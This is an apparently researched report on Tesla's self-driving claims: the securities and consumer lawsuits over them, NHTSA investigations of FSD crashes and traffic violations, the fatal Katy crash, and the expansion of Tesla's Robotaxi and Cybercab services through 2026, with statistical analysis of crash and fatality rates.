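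Judge Araceli Martínez-Olguín dismissed the case on 30 September 2024. She ruled that some of the statements were forecasts that federal law protects, some were too vague to sue over, and others were not false when Tesla or Musk made them, according to Bloomberg Law's *Tesla, Musk Get Investor Lawsuit Over Self-Driving Tech Tossed* (2024).

Congress created the protection for forecasts in 1995 so that companies could discuss their plans without being sued whenever they missed a target. A forecast is generally protected if the company attaches meaningful warnings, or if investors cannot show that the speaker actually knew it was false. Musk's prediction of a million robotaxis in 2020 is clearly a forecast. To win a case over it, investors would need evidence that he did not believe it in April 2019, and the fact that it did not come true would not be enough.

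Investors also have to present facts that strongly suggest intentional deception or serious recklessness before they can demand the company's internal documents. These investors pointed to Musk's close involvement in the work and to his share sales, which brought in about $39.4 billion. Martínez-Olguín was not persuaded that Musk knew more than he disclosed or was profiting at other shareholders' expense, according to Insurance Journal (2024).

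Tesla engineer CJ Moore said that Musk's tweet did not match engineering reality, according to the DMV's notes from March 2021. The notes are good evidence that Musk was wrong and that someone at Tesla knew it, but they do not show that Musk agreed with Moore, and what Musk believed is difficult to prove. Someone who is sincerely and repeatedly overoptimistic has a better defence to securities fraud than someone who privately has doubts.

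The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, upheld the dismissal on 2 December 2025, finding that the investors had failed to allege either a false statement or an intention to deceive. It did not rule that Musk's predictions were reasonable. In January 2026 it refused to rehear the case (Mealey's, *9th Circuit Won’t Rehear Case Alleging Tesla Misled About Self-Driving Technology*, 2026).

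In April 2026, Tesla relied on that result when it asked a court to dismiss a newer investor lawsuit, arguing that it had already defeated "nearly identical allegations" (Ruscoe, 2026, *Tesla Wants Out Of Investor Suit Over Its Self-Driving Goals*).

### Why buyers got further

Car buyers have had more success with a claim about hardware. Thomas LoSavio paid $8,000 for Enhanced Autopilot and Full Self-Driving on a Model S. He had seen two statements by Musk, about the hardware in new Teslas and about how far a car could go without a human in the driver's seat, according to PropertyCasualty360 (2025).

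Unlike Musk's robotaxi forecast, Tesla's claim that new cars already had the hardware for full self-driving described the car as sold. It was true or false on the day of the sale, even if nobody could be certain which until Tesla finished the software.

California's consumer laws also require less proof from a plaintiff than federal securities law. Under some of them, buyers can win by showing that an advertisement was likely to mislead a reasonable customer, without proving that the company meant to deceive anyone. Musk's sincerity would not be a defence to those claims, though it could help Tesla against LoSavio's fraud claim.

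Starting in September 2022, Tesla owners filed five lawsuits, which the court combined. In 2023 a judge sent some of the owners to private arbitration, as their sales contracts required, and dismissed the remaining claims. LoSavio, an owner who had opted out of arbitration, continued with a revised complaint.

On 18 August 2025, Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California allowed the plaintiff to represent two groups of California buyers (*Redacted Order Certifying Classes and Appointing Counsel*, 2025). The first group bought Full Self-Driving between October 2016 and May 2017, and the second bought it from then until July 2024 and opted out of arbitration, according to Claims Journal. Few customers opt out of arbitration clauses, so the second group probably excludes most people who bought Full Self-Driving in that period. Lin refused to include people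 who bought only Enhanced Autopilot, because its main features did not depend on the car ever driving itself.

To sue as a group, buyers normally have to show that they all saw roughly the same claim. This can be difficult when a carmaker runs different advertisements in different places. But Tesla did not pay for traditional advertising and reached customers through its own website, its events and Musk's Twitter account, according to the legal blog's summary, *class certification partly granted in Tesla self-driving case*. Lin thought it reasonable to infer that people considering such an expensive option had seen Tesla's claims about it on its website.

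Tesla is challenging that inference at the Ninth Circuit. In a brief reported in March 2026, it argued that LoSavio had not presented enough evidence that buyers saw the statements, according to Mealey's *Tesla Says Certified Class Did Not Prove Members Saw ‘Self-Driving’ Claim* (2026). The objection has some merit, because a buyer may have relied on a friend, a test drive or a salesperson. If Tesla wins, each owner would have to sue separately over a few thousand dollars, and most probably wouldn't bother. The Ninth Circuit does not appear to have decided the appeal by December 2026, so Lin's order is the latest ruling.

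Lin's order did not decide whether Tesla misled anyone. But the buyers' case has become stronger since Musk conceded in April 2026 that cars with Hardware 3 could not run unsupervised FSD. Tesla can still dispute what each buyer saw and how much money they lost, but its claim that those cars had all the hardware they needed will be harder to defend.

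## FSD under federal investigation, 2024 to 2026

When NHTSA closed its Autopilot investigation in April 2024, it left out 75 crashes involving FSD Beta because FSD Beta was a different package. It opened a defect investigation of FSD in October 2024. In August 2025 it began auditing Tesla's late crash reports, and that October it opened a second defect investigation of FSD. As of early December 2026, NHTSA does not appear to have closed any of these three cases or obtained a recall from them.

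| Case | Opened | Teslas covered | Evidence | Stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crashes in poor visibility | October 2024 | 3.2 million | Nine crashes, one of them fatal, and six more under study | Engineering analysis since March 2026 |
| Traffic violations | October 2025 | 2.9 million | 80 complaints and reports by December 2025 | Preliminary evaluation |
| Late crash reports | August 2025 | 2.6 million | 123 reports | Audit |

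### Crashes in glare, fog and dust

After Tesla dropped radar, FSD depended entirely on cameras, and low sun, fog or dust can blind them. Tesla therefore added software to detect when visibility is too poor for the cameras and alert the driver. NHTSA calls this software the degradation detection system.

By October 2024 NHTSA knew of four crashes in which a Tesla using FSD had driven into glare, fog or airborne dust. One crash killed a pedestrian and another caused an injury, according to NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2024). The agency opened a preliminary evaluation covering 2.4 million cars.

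By March 2026 the count had risen to nine crashes, including two reported by Tesla. In the crashes that investigators reviewed, the software either failed to detect that the cameras were impaired or gave no alert until just before impact. In several, FSD also lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), which opened the engineering analysis, expanded the investigation to 3,203,754 cars, partly by adding newer models.

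The timing of the alert matters as much as the alert itself. If a Tesla is approaching a stopped vehicle at 60 mph and its driver relies on the alert, one second of warning is too little for even a quick driver to touch the brake before impact. With three seconds, that driver could slow to about 29 mph before hitting the vehicle, and with four, the driver could stop on a dry road.

In *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), a letter sent to Tesla in July, NHTSA wrote that drivers in the nine crashes may not have known that conditions had impaired FSD, or that they needed to step in. Tesla can fairly reply that drivers can see fog and glare for themselves and that its manual tells them to keep watching, but drivers cannot see the camera images. If FSD has handled a low sun on twenty evenings, the driver has little reason to expect trouble on the next one.

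Tesla began work on an update to the detection software on 28 June 2024, the day after it reported the fatal crash to NHTSA. Tesla concluded from its own analysis that the update "may have affected" three of the nine crashes, which could mean anything from preventing them to sounding an alert slightly earlier. The update would apparently have made no difference in the other six. In March 2026 NHTSA still did not know when Tesla had released the update or which cars had it.

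On an earnings call in April 2025, Tesla also described a more ambitious remedy, "direct photon-counting", which it said eliminated the effect of glare on its cameras. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), which closed the preliminary evaluation, recounts this claim. The idea is to give the neural network the camera sensor's raw readings, before ordinary image processing discards detail in very bright or dark areas. This could help with a low sun, but it can do much less in thick fog or dust, which block light from the road ahead.

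In the July letter, NHTSA asked which cars and software versions use photon counting, and whether it would have helped in each crash. It also asked for everything related to an internal Tesla document titled "Radar Saves Us", which the agency considered particularly relevant to what Tesla understood about the limits of cameras. The document's contents are not public.

NHTSA also requested measurements that could settle much of the dispute. It asked for the greatest distance at which FSD can detect an object in clear air, fog, smoke and glare, and for how long the software takes to detect that the view has deteriorated and then to alert the driver. It also asked for monthly mileage in each driving mode since July 2024.

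Owners had used the system for more than eight billion miles by early 2026, and only nine of these crashes are known. But most of those miles were presumably in good visibility, and the count may be too low. Tesla told investigators that limits in how it stored and labelled data had kept it from identifying such crashes consistently.

NHTSA defines the suspected defect as a failure to detect poor visibility and warn the driver, so a recall would not necessarily require Tesla to add radar. Tesla might be able to satisfy the agency with software that slows the car or returns control to the driver sooner. That would make FSD less convenient, and returning control would not work in a car without a driver.

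### Red lights and the wrong side of the road

In October 2025 NHTSA opened its investigation of FSD breaking traffic law. It had 58 reports, 44 of them complaints and the rest from Tesla's crash filings and the media. Fourteen of the incidents were crashes, which injured 23 people and killed nobody. NHTSA's *Traffic safety violations while Full Self Driving ("FSD") is engaged* (2025) breaks down the main allegations:

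| What FSD allegedly did | Complaints | Tesla crash reports | Media reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Went through a red light, did not stay stopped at one, or misread the signal | 18 | 6 | 1 |
| Entered opposing lanes or tried to turn the wrong way into a road | 18 | 2 | 2 |
| Went straight from a turn-only lane, or turned from a through lane | 6 | 4 | 1 |

Some incidents involved more than one of these errors, so the rows overlap. All six red-light crashes in Tesla's reports were collisions with other vehicles in the intersection, and four caused injuries. In at least some incidents, the car stopped completely at the red light and then set off.

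Several incidents happened at the same intersection in Joppa, Maryland. NHTSA worked with the state's police and transport authority and concluded that the fault might be repeatable. Tesla has since taken action at that intersection, but this does not show that FSD will drive correctly at others with a similar layout.

Only three of the 44 complaints involved a crash, so drivers often corrected the car or were lucky. Tesla's reports can't be used to measure how often that happens, because the federal reporting order covers only crashes.

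By 3 December 2025 NHTSA had 62 complaints, 14 company reports and four media reports, 80 in all, according to its *Information Request ID PE25012-01* (2025). The agency gave Tesla until 19 January 2026 to answer its questions. Tesla asked for five more weeks on most of them, partly because a keyword search had produced thousands of records, most of them irrelevant. Tesla still had 8,313 records to check by hand and could check about 300 a day.

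NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for PE25012-01* (2026) records that Tesla then expected to analyse ten relevant incidents a week. If just 1 percent of the remaining records proved relevant, the analysis would take another eight weeks. NHTSA granted the extension to 23 February, and Tesla said it would probably need a second one. The case does not appear to have moved beyond a preliminary evaluation by December 2026. By then, NHTSA was also considering a petition about driverless Robotaxis speeding in school zones, according to its *Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones* (2026).

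### Does a watching driver have time?

Better attention checks might have prevented many of the Autopilot crashes, in which drivers missed hazards in plain view. In the traffic-law investigation, the car itself may create the hazard by moving suddenly, and a driver who is watching the road, as Tesla asks, could still react too late. NHTSA is examining whether such moves "forestall the driver's supervision".

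If a Tesla waiting at a red light pulls away at a normal pace, one-fifth of the acceleration of gravity, it reaches a lane of crossing traffic 20 feet ahead in 2.5 seconds. A driver who reacts in 1.5 seconds and brakes hard stops the car after about nine feet. A driver who takes 2.5 seconds and brakes half as hard stops it about 12 feet into the crossing traffic. Such a delay would be natural, because many drivers would first look up to see whether the light had turned green.

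A driver can have even less time to react when the car swerves into an oncoming lane. Two cars heading toward each other, each going 45 mph, close a 400-foot gap in about three seconds. The quicker driver would have 1.5 seconds left to steer back, and the slower one half a second.

Some of the people who complained about FSD said they had no warning. Showing what the software is about to do could give drivers more time to react, but they would have to look away from the road to see a planned path on the center screen. An audible alert would let them keep watching the road, though the software can hardly sound one for a mistake it has not detected.

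NHTSA asked Tesla to judge, for each crash, whether an attentive driver could have intervened. It also asked for a timeline starting 30 seconds before the violation, including what FSD detected, what it planned and whether it classed the driver as attentive. The answers matter because Tesla's main defence is to blame the driver, which is hard to do if no attentive driver could have prevented the crash.

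### Texting while FSD drives

In 2024, Tesla made its checks on driver attention less intrusive by switching mainly to the cabin camera. At the company's annual meeting in November 2025, while NHTSA was asking how much time drivers have to intervene, Musk said Tesla was almost comfortable with people texting while FSD drove, and would look at the safety statistics before allowing it.

The next month, in the same week as NHTSA's letter, someone on X asked Musk whether the latest version of FSD allowed texting while driving. He answered that it did, depending on the surrounding traffic. This contradicted Tesla's manual, and state laws on texting still applied.

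Musk argues for looser checks because people will text anyway. If FSD warns them, they may switch it off, text while steering the car themselves, and then switch it back on, which is more dangerous than texting with FSD on. This is plausible, and Tesla has the data to test it. The company could publish how often drivers turn FSD off after a phone warning and how often they crash in the next minute.

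Linking the rule to traffic also makes some sense, because there is less to hit on an empty road. But FSD detects traffic with the same cameras that failed to detect vehicles ahead in the poor-visibility crashes. If they miss traffic, FSD could relax the checks just when the driver needs to look up. At 45 mph, a driver who reads a message for three seconds travels almost 200 feet and uses up all the time available in the oncoming-lane example.

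Tesla's June 2026 update tracks the driver's gaze more precisely. Tesla chooses how long a driver may look away, so it could use this tracking either to catch drivers looking at their phones or to allow longer glances.

### Crash reports that arrived months late

Investigators learn of many of these crashes from Tesla's reports. In August 2025 NHTSA opened an audit because Tesla had submitted many of those reports several months or more after the crashes. NHTSA's *Compliance with Standing General Order 2021-01 Reporting Requirements* (2025) lists 123 reports, most of which Tesla was required to file within one or five days of learning about the crash.

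Tesla sent many of the late reports in a single batch and others over time. It blamed the delays on a problem with its data collection, which it said it had fixed. NHTSA is checking whether that explanation is correct and whether any reports are still missing or incomplete. Tesla's answers to the audit were due in January 2026, and NHTSA does not appear to have announced a result.

One of the four crashes that prompted the poor-visibility case is on the audit's list. It killed a pedestrian on 28 November 2023, and Tesla reported it seven months later, on 27 June 2024. That gap alone does not prove a violation, because the deadline runs from the day the company learns of a crash. But NHTSA opened the case less than four months after receiving the report, and might have acted earlier if it had known about the crash sooner.

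A severe crash can also destroy the equipment that sends data to Tesla, as Senator Markey's office pointed out in its June 2026 letter. Tesla's automatic system then receives nothing, so the crashes most likely to be missing or reported late may include some of the worst.

### The crash in Katy, Texas

On the evening of 19 June 2026, a Model 3 drove through the front of a brick house in Katy, near Houston, and killed 76-year-old Martha Avila. The driver, a 44-year-old man delivering for DoorDash, told police he had been using FSD. NHTSA and the NTSB both opened investigations.

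Musk replied that the story made no sense because FSD drives slowly through neighbourhoods. Ashok Elluswamy, Tesla's head of AI, said the driver had overridden the software by pressing the accelerator all the way down. In a post quoted in The Straits Times' *US opens probe of fatal Tesla crash into Texas home* (2026), he wrote that the car reached 73 mph and that the pedal was still down after the crash.

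The NTSB's preliminary findings in July supported Elluswamy. FSD had been on, but data recovered from the car showed that the driver overrode it by pressing the accelerator to 100 percent. The road ended at a junction where traffic had to turn right, and the car went straight on at more than 70 mph in a 30 mph zone. The crash happened in daylight, in clear weather and on a dry road, according to the NTSB's *Passenger Vehicle Collision with Residence* (2026).

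According to court records reported in ABC7 Chicago's *Man charged with manslaughter after Tesla crashes into Texas home, killing woman* (2026), the driver had used FSD on several deliveries that day without trouble. Investigators allege that he pressed the accelerator just before the crash and rolled through a stop sign. The pedal was fully down within six seconds. He did not brake, and investigators found no mechanical fault. They found searches on his phone including "Tesla FSD too timid".

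The driver told investigators that he last remembered being on a highway with FSD on, and that he then "passed out". Tests found no sign of a seizure, stroke or heart attack, and no alcohol or street drugs. Police arrested him on 1 July on a manslaughter charge. He had not entered a plea by mid-July, according to ABC News' *Driver in deadly Tesla crash pressed accelerator to 100% before hitting house* (2026). Avila's family is suing the driver and Tesla.

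The evidence so far makes it unlikely that FSD sped the car up, but it does not establish why the driver's foot was on the accelerator. He may have been impatient with the software, mistaken the accelerator for the brake, or lost consciousness with his foot on it. The searches are consistent with impatience but provide little evidence of what he did in those six seconds. Neither agency has published what the cabin camera recorded, whether the car warned him, or whether FSD was still steering.

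Those details matter for judging the car's design as well as the driver's guilt. Drivers need to be able to override FSD, for example to get out of the way of another car. But if the camera detected that the driver was unconscious, the car could in principle treat a fully pressed accelerator on a residential street as a sign of trouble. The NTSB is examining both driver engagement and the system's performance, and expects to publish its final report 12 to 24 months after opening the case, according to Bloomberg News' *NTSB Opens Probe Into Fatal Tesla Crash in Texas*.

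Few crashes get a special investigation from NHTSA. By June 2026 the agency had opened 46 in a decade into Teslas using driver assistance, according to ABC News' *Top auto regulator opens special probe* (2026). In October, Lambert's *Tesla confirms Autopilot/FSD was 'engaged' when car crossed a median* (2026) described a New Jersey crash in which a Tesla crossed a highway median and killed Phillip Eastman, a school board member. Tesla reported that driver assistance was engaged but withheld the details, so outsiders cannot tell whether the software steered across the median or the driver overrode it, as in Katy.

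### Closed cases, safety tests and approval in Europe

NHTSA does not always find against Tesla. In 2026 it closed an investigation of Actually Smart Summon without seeking a recall. The feature drives an empty car slowly across a parking lot to its owner. In December, AutoSpies' *Feds Slam The Door On Tesla Sudden Acceleration Claims* (2026) reported that regulators had rejected claims of sudden acceleration in 2.2 million Teslas and concluded that drivers had pressed the wrong pedal. That decision did not concern FSD, but it is a reason to be careful with any driver's claim that the car accelerated by itself.

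In 2026 the Model Y also passed the new driver-assistance tests that NHTSA had added to its ratings programme for new cars. They cover pedestrian automatic braking, lane-keeping assistance and two blind-spot features. Passing is good evidence that the Model Y can prevent some common crashes, but these are separate safety features, tested in set situations on a track. The tests do not measure how FSD handles red lights or camera glare, or whether the driver is paying attention.

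European approval is more relevant because it covers FSD itself. Carmakers in the United States certify their own vehicles, so Tesla could release FSD to customers there without a regulator's permission, but in the European Union it had to apply first. Tesla used Article 39 of the EU's vehicle-approval law, which allows new technology that does not fit existing rules if the maker shows that it is at least as safe as those rules require. One country's authority can provisionally approve the technology for its own territory, and other countries can then choose to accept that approval.

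Tesla applied for approval through the Dutch vehicle authority, the RDW, and in 2026 the Netherlands and other European countries allowed customers to use FSD under supervision. Regulators with no stake in Musk's timetable had therefore examined the system and judged it acceptable on their roads. Their decision does not resolve the American investigations, which concern particular failures across several years of software and hardware. The approvals also depend on drivers noticing the system's mistakes in time, as FSD does in the United States.

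## Teslas without a driver, 2025 to December 2026

A driver using FSD is supposed to catch the software's mistakes. When Tesla opened its Robotaxi service in Austin, Texas, on 22 June 2025, it gave that job to safety monitors rather than passengers. These employees usually sat in the front passenger seat and could stop the car or take over.

Tesla started its Robotaxi service with about a dozen Model Ys. It planned to avoid bad weather and difficult intersections and not to carry anyone under 18, according to Insurance Journal's *NHTSA Contacts Tesla on Robotaxi Issues Seen in Online Videos* (2025). Most of the invited riders promoted Tesla's cars or shares, and many posted videos of trouble-free trips. Other videos showed Robotaxis entering the wrong lane, speeding, braking suddenly and dropping people off in intersections. Phil Koopman of Carnegie Mellon told Reuters that it was very early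 to have so many examples of poor driving. Alain Kornhauser of Princeton thought the car had handled the situations very well.

NHTSA contacted Tesla the day after the launch. On 1 July it sent a letter asking for details, including the size of the fleet. According to Bloomberg Law's *NHTSA Staff Sought Ride in Tesla Robotaxis in Austin Last Month* (2025), Tesla answered in meetings about a month later and asked the agency to keep its answers confidential, so they are not public.

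In October 2025 Musk expected to remove the monitors from large parts of Austin by the end of the year. Tesla gave its first public rides without them on 22 January 2026, in a few cars, and extended driverless rides to its whole Austin service area in June. On 20 August, Bonk (2026) reported in *Tesla's Robotaxi fleet might finally be driving around Austin unsupervised* that the fleet there seemed to have only just become fully driverless. The June and August dates could both be right if some cars still carried monitors after June.

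Tesla then added seven more metro areas, all in Texas and Florida:

| Metro area | First driverless rides in 2026 | Service area in square miles |
|---|---|---|
| Austin | 22 January | 690 |
| Dallas | 18 April | 150 |
| Houston | 18 April | 254 |
| Miami | 3 July | 59 |
| Orlando | 21 July | 26 |
| Tampa | 21 July | 24 |
| Fort Worth | 2 November | 144 |
| San Antonio | 9 November | 274 |

Tesla had planned to open its Robotaxi service in seven more cities in the first half of 2026 but opened in two. Musk defended the pace to investors that year, saying that if a Robotaxi injured even one person, the injury would make headlines around the world and regulators would clamp down at once.

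### How the service works

A trip must start and end inside the geofence. The eight areas cover about 1,600 square miles, or half a percent of the combined area of Texas and Florida. A geofence lets Tesla test the software repeatedly on the same roads and exclude places the cars handle badly. Since 12 November the service has run 24 hours a day in all eight areas.

Tesla can limit Robotaxis to certain roads more easily than to certain weather. Because nobody is there to take over when fog or a low sun blinds the cameras, Tesla has to keep the cars off the road in such conditions or have them stop safely.

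A car that stops because it cannot decide what to do may also block the road until somebody moves it. Tesla can recover stuck cars remotely, so the service still relies on people outside the car. Someone who could control a car remotely could also crash it. Musk told shareholders on 3 December that it would be dangerous to give this ability to "everyone on the internet", according to *Elon Musk Is "99% Confident" Tesla's Unsupervised Self-Driving Will Work Everywhere* (Ehsan, 2026).

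In the San Francisco Bay Area, Tesla's Robotaxi service still has a person at the wheel. Tesla's *Q2 2026 Update* (2026) states that the cars there use FSD (Supervised) and that the company operates under a California charter-carrier permit, the kind that limousine firms hold. That permit is for cars with a driver, so Tesla would need further state permits, including one from the DMV, to remove the driver. The Bay Area service covers 1,096 square miles, more than any of the eight driverless areas. Its cars had driven more than a million supervised miles by October 2025.

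### The Cybercab

Tesla began carrying passengers in the Cybercab in Austin on 3 September 2026. The company had started producing the car in Texas that spring and given employees rides on the factory grounds in July. It brought the Cybercab to Dallas on 19 November and planned to start in Miami on 10 December.

A Model Y with nobody in the driver's seat still has controls that a person could use in an emergency or when the car gets stuck, but a Cybercab has none. The Texas Tribune noted that its passengers cannot take control, and cited a February Pew survey in which seven in ten American adults said they would be uncomfortable riding in a driverless car. Early reviewers found the ride smooth but complained of long waits, hesitant driving, trouble with the doors and drop-offs in the wrong place.

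NHTSA began asking questions the day the Cybercab entered service. It opened an audit of how Tesla had certified a car without a driver, steering wheel or brake pedal, since many federal safety standards were written for cars that have them. The agency sent Tesla 21 requests for information, and Tesla asked for more time. NHTSA extended the deadline by 30 days, to 30 October, according to *特斯拉加速切割“旧故事”，马斯克回应“FSD入华* (苏, 2026), a Chinese report on Tesla's third-quarter results. The agency does not appear to have announced a conclusion by early December.

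### How many cars

Published counts of the fleet differ by a factor of almost ten. Much of the difference is growth, because Tesla was adding cars quickly, and the rest comes from what each source counts:

| Date in 2026 | Cars | What the figure covers |
|---|---|---|
| Early September | Just over 200 | Driverless cars in six metro areas, according to the website Robotaxi Tracker |
| Early September | About 420 | Robotaxis registered in Texas, 45 of them Cybercabs |
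| 9 October | About 1,000 | NHTSA's estimate of the Robotaxis that a petition concerned |
| 21 October | 811 | Cars authorised to drive themselves in Texas, 449 of them Cybercabs |
| 2 December | More than 1,300 | The whole fleet, according to Robotaxi Tracker |
| 4 December | 1,958 | Robotaxis registered in Texas, 1,224 of them Cybercabs |

Robotaxi Tracker relies on public data and sightings people send in, so it can miss cars, particularly new ones. The Texas register can overcount because it includes cars that Tesla may use, whether or not they are carrying passengers. Tesla added 200 Cybercabs to it in one day in November. NHTSA's 1,000 is a round estimate of how many vehicles a possible defect could affect, which may differ from the number working on a given day.

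Tesla said in mid-October that 300 Cybercabs were operating in Austin, according to the Chinese news report *特斯拉自动驾驶出租车因学区超速遭NHTSA调查，涉及约1000台车辆* (IT之家, 2026). About a week later, the state had authorised 449. If both figures are accurate, about a third of the authorised Cybercabs were not yet in service. A fair estimate for early December is therefore 1,300 to 2,000 cars, with the lower end more likely for those taking passengers.

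### How many miles

Tesla's differing totals for miles driven with nobody supervising in the car are consistent, because they run to different dates. The company reported 380,000 miles in late July and more than a million on 3 September, according to *Tesla Robotaxi fleet hits one million* (James, 2026). Its third-quarter report gave a total for the end of September, which 苏 converted to almost 3.2 million kilometres, or just under two million miles. The figure of 3.3 million miles dates from about 21 October, when Tesla published that report and spoke to investors.

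By these figures, the cars drove about 260,000 miles a week in September and about 430,000 a week in the first three weeks of October. That is growth of roughly 16 percent a week, which is consistent with the double-digit weekly growth Tesla described.

On 2 December Tesla announced ten million "autonomous" miles. Kothari, in *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles*, noted that the company had not said whether this included supervised rides or testing. If driverless mileage had kept growing by 10 to 16 percent a week after October, it would have reached roughly seven to nine million by then. The cars had also covered about two million paid miles with an employee aboard by July. Together these come to about ten million, so the announced figure probably includes both, though faster growth in November could also have brought driverless miles alone to ten million.

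### Waymo's lead

In late October Musk declared victory over Waymo because Robotaxis had driven more miles than Waymo's cars in Austin for one week. Lambert (2026), in *Musk declares Tesla Robotaxi win over Waymo*, replied that Waymo still drove seven times as many miles a week nationally as Tesla's Robotaxis. Tesla launched the service in Austin and has its largest driverless service area there, so it was the most likely place for Tesla to overtake Waymo.

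In September Waymo had more than 4,000 driverless cars, while Robotaxi Tracker counted about 200 for Tesla. By October Waymo was completing more than 500,000 paid rides a week and operating in 15 large American cities. Its cars had driven more than 200 million miles by August.

Tesla is growing faster, however, and the gap in mileage could become much smaller during 2027. If Tesla's weekly mileage kept rising by 10 percent a week and Waymo's stayed flat, Tesla would close a sevenfold gap in about 20 weeks. Neither is likely, because Waymo is expanding too and no fleet can grow that fast for long. On 10 November Tesla passed Waymo in registered driverless vehicles in Texas, by 1,302 to 1,297.

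Kothari noted that Waymo took ten years to drive its first ten million miles, while Tesla reached that figure less than 18 months after opening its service. The comparison somewhat favors Tesla, because Waymo began when hardly anyone knew how to build a driverless car, and Tesla's count leaves out the years it spent developing the software in customers' cars. But it supports part of Musk's old argument about scale, since once Tesla judged its software ready, it could use a car it was already building in large numbers.

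Tesla still relies on cameras alone, while Waymo and Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, also use radar and lidar. Tesla's expansion shows that a camera-only car can carry paying passengers with nobody at the wheel in favourable places. Judging whether it does so as safely as a car with more sensors requires evidence about crashes, and Waymo has published far more of that than Tesla has.

### The crashes

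In January 2026 Electrek estimated that Robotaxis had crashed once every 55,000 miles, based on Tesla's reports to NHTSA and the mileage the company had disclosed. It estimated that human drivers crash about once every 200,000 miles, including crashes that are never reported to police. By that comparison, Robotaxis crashed almost four times as often as human drivers, even with monitors aboard to prevent crashes.

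The estimate rested on only nine crashes in about half a million miles. Chance strongly affects a count that small, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from one crash every 30,000 miles to one every 120,000. Even one every 120,000 miles is worse than one every 200,000.

The comparison is still unfair to Tesla in two ways. Companies have to report even minor crashes of driverless cars, but people rarely report scraping a post in a parking lot. The Robotaxis also drove almost entirely on city streets, whereas the human average includes highways.

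The count also includes crashes that were someone else's fault, such as when another driver hits a Robotaxi from behind at a red light. Tesla withheld the written accounts of those early crashes, as it does for nearly all of its driver-assistance crashes, so outsiders could not sort them by fault. The other fields in the crash data give the injury, the speed and the object struck, which help show how serious a crash was but often not who caused it.

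The monitors also make the early record hard to interpret. They may have prevented crashes, which would mean the software alone was less safe than the record suggests, but no one can know how many without Tesla's data on interventions. On the other hand, the cars now use newer software than they did in 2025.

The driverless miles since January 2026 offer a cleaner test. Over 3.3 million miles, a fleet that crashed once every 55,000 miles would have about 60 crashes, and one that crashed once every 200,000 miles would have about 17. A difference that large is very unlikely to be due to chance. For the test to be useful, Tesla would need to report mileage and crashes separately for driverless and supervised trips, and publish enough about each crash for others to judge who was at fault.

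### Speeding near schools

On 23 September 2026 NHTSA received a petition alleging that Robotaxis break the speed limit in active school zones. Anyone may petition the agency to investigate a possible defect. On 9 October NHTSA opened a review, covering both Model Ys and Cybercabs, to decide whether to grant the petition and start an investigation. Federal law gives the agency 120 days from the filing to decide, which would run to late January 2027.

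NHTSA has so far listed four reports, one complaint and three social media posts that the petitioner supplied, and no crashes or injuries. Four reports are too few to show how often the cars speed near schools, but they can show a repeating fault, because every Robotaxi with the same software is likely to make the same mistake at the same sign.

School zones are hard for software because the lower speed limit usually applies only at certain hours or while a light is flashing. A stored speed limit will be wrong for part of the day, so the car has to read the sign and determine whether the lower limit is in force.

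Braking distance increases faster than speed. A car braking hard on a dry road can stop in about 19 feet from 20 mph, but needs about 43 feet from 30 mph. After the first 19 feet, the faster car would still be travelling at 22 mph.

When a Tesla has no driver, the company is responsible for the car's speed. Waymo has the same kind of problem, and federal regulators have also examined how its cars behave around school buses and in low-speed zones.

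### What a few million miles can prove

Even if no Robotaxi had killed anyone in the service's first 3.3 million driverless miles, that good record would be very little evidence about the risk of death.

When no events have occurred in a given number of miles, statisticians take three events in that distance as the highest plausible rate, at 95 percent confidence. For Tesla's 3.3 million miles without a death, that limit is one death every 1.1 million miles. The American average is one every 80 to 90 million, so Tesla's record could not rule out a death rate more than 70 times the average.

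The data could not show whether the service was safe. A fleet as safe as the average American vehicle would have about a 96 percent chance of covering 3.3 million miles without a death, and a fleet ten times as deadly would still have about a two in three chance. No one has reason to think the cars are that dangerous.

| Driverless miles without a death | Highest plausible death rate | Compared with one per 80 million miles |
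|---|---|---|
| 3.3 million | One per 1.1 million miles | 73 times |
| 10 million | One per 3.3 million miles | 24 times |
| 100 million | One per 33 million miles | 2.4 times |
| 240 million | One per 80 million miles | Equal |

At half a million miles a week, Tesla would take more than nine years to reach 240 million. If weekly mileage kept growing by 10 percent a week, it would take about 40 weeks, but by the end the fleet would have to drive some 46 times as many miles a week as it did in October. Waymo has driven more than 200 million miles, which is already near the scale needed to count and compare deaths.

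Tesla can learn faster from injuries, air bag deployments and near misses than from deaths, because they are far more common. A few million miles can show whether they are rare or frequent. They are an imperfect guide to deaths, though, because a car that avoids minor collisions may still fail to detect a truck across a dark road.

The uncertainty would matter much more if Tesla released the same software to its customers. A million cars, each driving 10,000 miles a year, would cover ten billion miles. At the ordinary American death rate, crashes over that distance would kill between 110 and 125 people a year. If the software doubled that rate, more than a hundred additional people would die each year, and no one could have detected the danger from the Robotaxi record so far.

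### When customers' cars might follow

Musk had promised unsupervised driving in customers' cars for 2025, and Tesla later moved the target to late 2026. On the October 2026 earnings call, Tesla delayed it again, to about the second quarter of 2027. Electrek reported that it would work only inside Robotaxi areas, with trials possible in December. According to *Tesla will let you add your Model Y to its Robotaxi fleet* (Mehrotra, 2026), customers' Model Ys would also join the fleet in the second quarter of 2027, using version 15 of FSD, but Tesla had not yet explained what owners would earn or who would insure the cars.

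The geographical limit makes the plan more believable, because Tesla would be releasing the software where it had already tested it without drivers and could withdraw it from an area that proved difficult. It also makes the plan less valuable, since an owner in Chicago or Seattle would gain nothing at first, and an owner in Dallas would have to start supervising again at the edge of the service area. The car would need to warn the owner well before that point and stop safely if the owner did not respond.

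Tesla's forecasts since the launch have continued to slip, though some by months rather than years. VectorShift's *2025 q3 summary*, a machine-written summary of an earnings call, records the first two in the table:

| When | What Musk or Tesla expected | Deadline | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | No monitors in large parts of Austin | End of 2025 | First rides without them in January 2026, and the whole area in June |
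| October 2025 | Robotaxi in about 8 to 10 metro areas | End of 2025 | Two by then, and nine by November 2026, including the Bay Area |
| January 2026 | Seven more cities | First half of 2026 | Two in April and three in July |
| 2026 | Unsupervised FSD for customers | Late 2026 | Tesla moved it to the second quarter of 2027 |
| October 2026 | First Cybercabs delivered to customers | End of 2026 | Tesla planned deliveries for December |
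| October 2026 | Customers' Model Ys working as Robotaxis | Second quarter of 2027 | Not yet due |
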